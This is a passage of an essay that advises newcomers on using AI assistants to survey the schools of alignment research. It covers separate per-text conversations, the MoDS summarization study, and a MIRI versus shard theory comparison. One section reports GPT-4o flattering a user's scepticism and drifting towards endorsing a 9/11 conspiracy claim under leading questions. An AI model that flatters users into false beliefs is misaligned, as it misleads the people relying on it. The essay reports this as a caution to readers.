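Defenders of assistants reasonably reply that many newcomers would have read nothing anyway, so summaries don't replace any reading for them. Summaries also help the others choose what to read. Suppose a school's main text and the best objections to it take three hours to read. A newcomer with six hours could cover only two of the eight schools, and without summaries would probably pick whichever ones a friend or a forum happened to mention. Eight short summaries, which take perhaps half an hour to read, would let the newcomer pick the two that seem most likely to change their mind. This works only if the summaries are accurate, because a bad one could lead the newcomer to skip the text they most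 needed.

Both sides could be right about different people. In this invented example, 20 of 100 newcomers would have read a primary text without an assistant.

| | The 20 who would have read anyway | The other 80 | Total who read a primary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an assistant | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| With an assistant | 10 | 15 | 25 |

Assistants have raised the number of readers from 20 to 25, although 10 of the original 20 have stopped reading. Someone who wants the public to be better informed would welcome the change, but someone who runs a research programme might not if the ten who stopped were the most likely to become good researchers.

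Researchers couldn't detect any of this from a survey that found 25 readers among 100 assistant users. They could detect it by running a randomized trial with a comparison group, asking everyone beforehand what they had recently read, and analyzing habitual readers separately. Detecting the overall rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,090 people in each group. The change among habitual readers is much larger, since half of them stop, so 20 of them in each group would be enough to detect it. That means about 100 people per group if one newcomer in five is a habitual reader.

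If assistants replace primary texts, habitual readers in the assistant group would open fewer of them than habitual readers in the comparison group, and would do worse at applying a school's view to a new case. If assistants are a first step toward primary texts, more people in the assistant group than in the comparison group would open at least one, and some of those texts would come from schools they had not heard of before.

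Forum operators could look for either pattern in their own records, but page views would be a poor measure because assistants with web search also fetch pages. A post on shard theory might appear to gain readers when the extra visits come only from software. Time spent on the page, comments and return visits by logged-in members would be better evidence that people are reading.

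## How a newcomer can use an assistant to survey the schools

A newcomer can guard against many of these faults by relying on people to choose the schools and the texts, and on the assistant mainly to explain them. The seven-step procedure below does this, though nobody seems to have tested it as a whole. Some steps are based on experiments about other subjects and others on judgment, and a table after the worked example shows which are which.

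### The steps in order

1. Start from a map of the field made by people, and write down six to eight schools. Unlike an assistant's list, a published map has known compilers. Arb Research wrote their review partly to show new researchers their options and the standing critiques. They leave out policy and most work on restraining AI, so MIRI's case for an international halt falls outside their scope. It helps to compare a second map, such as *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, and to add any school that the others often argue against. If nobody on the finished list thinks anybody else on it is wasting their time, the list is too narrow.

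2. Ask the assistant for several schools at once, then for those it left out, since models give many more valid answers when users ask for different ones. The newcomer could write, "List eight groups of alignment researchers who disagree about what makes the problem hard", and then, "Who thinks all of these will fail?" It is time to stop when the new names are only branches of schools already on the list, or when a web search can't trace them.

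3. Open a separate conversation for each school, with memory switched off, and attach a primary text. The newcomer should find the text on the web rather than rely on the assistant's reference, which may be wrong. They then tell the assistant to answer only from the text and to quote the sentence behind each claim. If a search of the text doesn't find a quoted sentence, the assistant has made it up or taken it from somewhere else.

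4. Ask for the school's strongest objection to a rival, and for the rival's reply. Someone who has heard only each school's case for itself may not notice where the schools conflict. The exchange has gone wrong if both sides end by agreeing that the field needs more research, or if the rival's own text already answers the objection.

5. Put the same questions to an assistant from a second developer. This is quicker than swapping company names and allegiances, though less thorough. Where the answers differ, the newcomer should go back to the text. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially if both assistants use the same examples.

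6. Read one primary text per school from beginning to end. A summary can leave people with little motivation to open the source, so it is best to set the time aside before talking to the assistant. A newcomer who finishes a text without finding anything the assistant left out has probably skimmed it.

7. A day later, write the school's case from memory in about 150 words, then check it against the text. This is a private version of the ideological Turing test. If the newcomer's version contains the assistant's phrases and none of the author's reasons, they have learned the summary and not the text.

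### Questioning each text separately

The evidence for separate conversations comes from *MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025), a system for summarizing documents that disagree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether law school is worth it. It is modelled on a panel discussion, in which a language model represents each document and another acts as moderator.

The system first picks the three passages in each document most relevant to the question. A model reads these and plans a few topics, such as cost and jobs. For each topic, the moderator chooses the documents that have something to contribute and writes a different question for each document's speaker. One speaker might be asked about market trends and another about graduates of elite universities. Each speaker finds the three passages in its document that best fit its question and lists their points for "yes" and for "no". The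 system files these points in an outline by topic, document and side. A model then writes the summary, which works best when it writes one topic at a time.

Balepur and colleagues compared this with eight other methods on 473 sets of about ten documents each. Every method used the same version of GPT-4. They measured coverage as the share of documents that a text cites. For balance, they compared the cited documents with an even split. If a share p of them favor "yes", the imbalance is

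p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)),

which is 0 for an even split and about 0.69 if all the documents are on one side. These are the results for summaries of three paragraphs on questions from a debating website:

| Method | Documents cited in the whole summary | Documents cited per paragraph | Imbalance per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 59% | 28% | 0.43 |
| Each document summarized separately, then merged | 79% | 36% | 0.30 |
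| MoDS | 87% | 61% | 0.13 |

On average, MoDS's paragraphs beat the next-best method by 38% on coverage and 48% on balance. They also came 59% closer to the documents' own split between "yes" and "no". In a separate evaluation, 76 people rated its summaries the most balanced and about as readable as the others.

For whole summaries, most of the improvement over a single prompt came from handling each document separately, which the simpler method in the middle row also does. In another test, Balepur and colleagues replaced the individual speakers with one shared prompt, and the outline's coverage on questions from web searches fell from 79.1% to 47.4%. It fell only to 77.4% when they kept the speakers but dropped the specially written questions. So a newcomer who can't think of a good question for each text should still get much of the benefit.

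A newcomer can copy the method by hand, acting as the moderator. They choose three or four sub-questions, open a separate conversation for each text, and word each sub-question to suit that text. They enter the answers in a table with a row for each sub-question and a column for each school, then write the comparison one row at a time.

The gain may be smaller today, because the GPT-4 version dates from 2023 and newer models probably handle many documents in one prompt better. An entry can also cite a document and still describe it inaccurately. The speakers put about one point in five on the wrong side, so the newcomer should check any surprising entry against the cited document.

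### Trying to make the assistant argue for a false claim

Newcomers can benefit from learning how easily an assistant agrees before they rely on its agreement. In *kbear's shortform*, kbear suggests taking a slightly cranky belief about physics, one you know is not a real discovery, and discussing it with a chatbot without holding back, while watching how the replies encourage you and how that feels. For anyone who feels the need, kbear advises setting a message limit beforehand, and closing the tab and talking to a friend once they notice the pull.

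*You can get LLMs to say almost anything you want* shows how this can happen. Its author asked GPT-4o whether the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, and it answered no. In a new conversation, the author asked why some people think they were, and then whether any of those people's reasons were plausible. By the second reply, GPT-4o was praising the author's scepticism. After a few more questions, it called a fully planned inside job "unproven, but not *impossible*". When the author mentioned the evidence against al-Qaeda, it moved back towards its first answer and presented its statements as compatible.

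A newcomer to alignment could test whether an assistant can be led to agree with a false claim, such as that MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand what people want, which Yudkowsky and Barnett both reject. They might start by asking "Why do some people think MIRI expected AI to misunderstand instructions?" and build on whatever the assistant concedes. For comparison, they could then argue for a true claim in the same way. Suppose that over many such attempts the assistant agrees with 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones (invented figures). Its agreement would then multiply the odds that a claim is true by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, raising the probability of a claim that started at 50% to 60%.

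The exercise teaches caution but doesn't help much with finding particular errors, as one reader told kbear. Another reader, who had told the model to push back, had never felt much of the pull. kbear reported trusting models less afterwards and getting less excited when talking to them, but conceded that "inoculate" might be the wrong word for the effect.

The more practical remedy in *You can get LLMs to say almost anything you want* is to paste a claim into a new conversation after the words "critically evaluate the following", without saying whose it is. When the author did this with GPT-4o's own reply about 9/11, the model criticized it for subtle bias. This check matters even more for newcomers who start to develop their own theory. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* warns that far more people have wrongly believed they made a discovery with a model's help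 than have really made one.

### Two schools on training with human feedback

Suppose a newcomer wants to know whether training on human feedback gives a system the values its developers intended. For the MIRI-style view, they choose MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay of about 7,500 words. For shard theory, they choose Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which is about half as long. Anyone who finds Turner too technical could begin with Filan's (2023) interview with Pope on whether superhuman AI will ruthlessly pursue one goal or have a mixture of desires that depend on context.

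The newcomer attaches MIRI's essay and writes, "Using only this text, explain what training on human feedback does to a system's goals. What does the tiger example add? Quote the sentence that supports each claim." In a separate conversation, they attach Turner's essay and write, "Using only this text, explain what reward does to a system during training. When would a system come to want reward itself? Which kinds of training has the author not analysed?"

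A newcomer who skipped this and asked for a quick comparison might get an answer like this invented one:

MIRI expects a system trained on human feedback to seek high ratings for their own sake. Shard theorists think this training mostly works, because they expect the system to absorb the human values behind the ratings.

This contrast gets both schools wrong, though it is easy to remember. MIRI writes that the method trains a system to produce outputs that it predicts people will rate highly, which could explain the first mistake. But MIRI argues in the same essay that AIs "won't wind up pursuing the objectives they're trained to pursue", and expects them to pursue unpredictable stand-ins instead. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and they ended up loving sweet and fatty food. A tiger that has learned not to eat its trainer has also learned the consequences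 of its behaviour, without coming to care whether the trainer survives.

Turner also uses evolution to argue that selecting for something need not produce a system that wants it. He thinks reward strengthens the thinking that led to it. A robot rewarded for putting trash in a can is probably attending to the trash at the time, so training strengthens its trash-collecting habits rather than a desire for reward. He doesn't conclude that these habits will match what the developers intended. He says he has not analysed systems that begin as language models and then learn from reward, although this is how developers make assistants.

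The newcomer's table now looks like this:

| Sub-question | MIRI-style view | Shard theory |
|---|---|---|
| Will the system mainly want high ratings? | Probably not | Probably not |
| What will it want instead? | Unpredictable stand-ins for what training rewarded | Often, things it was attending to when it earned reward |
| Can developers steer this? | Not reliably with present methods | Perhaps, through what they reward and when |
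| What happens as it becomes more capable? | The stand-ins come apart from what people want | It may protect the values it already has |

From this they can write a better answer:

"MIRI expects a system trained on human feedback to acquire unpredictable goals that become dangerous as it grows more capable. Turner thinks feedback strengthens whatever thinking earned the reward, which could include values the developers want, but he treats producing the right values as an unsolved problem. His essay doesn't analyse training that starts from a language model. Neither school expects the system to care mainly about ratings."

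Next, the newcomer attaches both essays and asks the assistant to write an objection from MIRI and Turner's reply, telling it that neither side should concede a point just to be polite. They can compare the result with a real exchange. Turner had outlined a way to train an AI to value diamonds by giving it increasingly hard tasks, each ending with a diamond and a reward. Soares, in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, objected that tasks hard enough to require thinking would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world. The system might come to care about glittering things or about being near diamonds, and its desire for diamonds might not survive when it reflected on its conflicting goals.

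Turner replied in the comments that he expected other values to form alongside the one for diamonds, not necessarily in place of it. A system that decided mainly by what led to more diamonds would reject a change to its values that led to fewer. He agreed that getting the diamond value to form properly is hard, and called this one of the main ways he expected the plan to fail. An invented exchange in which he claims that the right values form automatically would therefore misrepresent him. Other commenters used humans as a test case. One asked whether people would stop having children as they became more intelligent, and another answered that education and income already tend to go with having fewer children.

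The newcomer then pastes the corrected answer into an assistant from another developer, attaches both essays, and asks it to critique the answer. After reading the essays in full, they write each school's case from memory. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* recommends treating shard theory as a set of related claims and judging each separately, which is useful here because someone could accept Turner's account of what reward does and still agree with Soares about what happens when a system reflects on its values.

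The times below are estimates for these two schools, not measurements.

| Step | Estimated minutes | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| False-claim exercise | 15 | Users' anecdotes |
| Choosing schools from human-made maps | 20 | Judgment |
| Asking for several schools, then for others | 10 | Experiments on physicists, composers and other subjects |
| Separate conversations with texts attached | 40 | Experiments on documents that disagree |
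| Objection and reply | 30 | Judgment |
| Second developer's assistant | 20 | Experiments that found leans; judgment that this check catches them |
| Reading both texts | 90 | Experiments on gardening, health and other subjects |
| Writing from memory and checking | 60 | Judgment |

The total is four and three-quarter hours. Each additional school would add about two hours, so all eight would take nearly 17 hours. Someone with a single evening should cover fewer schools rather than skip the reading.

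### What course organizers and tool builders could add

A newcomer who misreads a text may also misgrade their own summary of it. Course organizers can ask members of each school to list the claims, reasons and qualifications that students should check their summaries against, and to grade some of the summaries. Organizers can also publish the wrong answers that students collect, with corrections, so that each school's members can see them.

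Organizers can also divide the work. If each student in a group of eight studies two schools, the group can cover every school twice in under five hours of work per person. Two students who have studied the same school with different assistants can compare notes before they explain it to the rest. Assigning the schools also prevents everyone from following up the same few names, which no student can prevent alone.

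Tool builders could automate the separate conversations by giving each school its own speaker and its own approved texts. They should probably have every school answer every question instead of letting a moderator choose which ones respond. When Balepur and colleagues drew responses from every document, coverage of the outline on web-search questions rose from 79.1% to 84.8%, although the average number of points per document fell from 3.6 to 3.2. With only eight schools, questioning every speaker would add only modest computation, and leaving one out could mislead a newcomer badly.

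The software could show the outline beside the answer and link each point to its passage, so readers can see which school has an empty row. It could also withhold the user's opinions from the speakers, so they have less opportunity to flatter. Builders can count how often each school appears across thousands of answers and repeat the count whenever they change the underlying model. They would still need people to choose the texts, and each school's members should have a say in which ones represent them.
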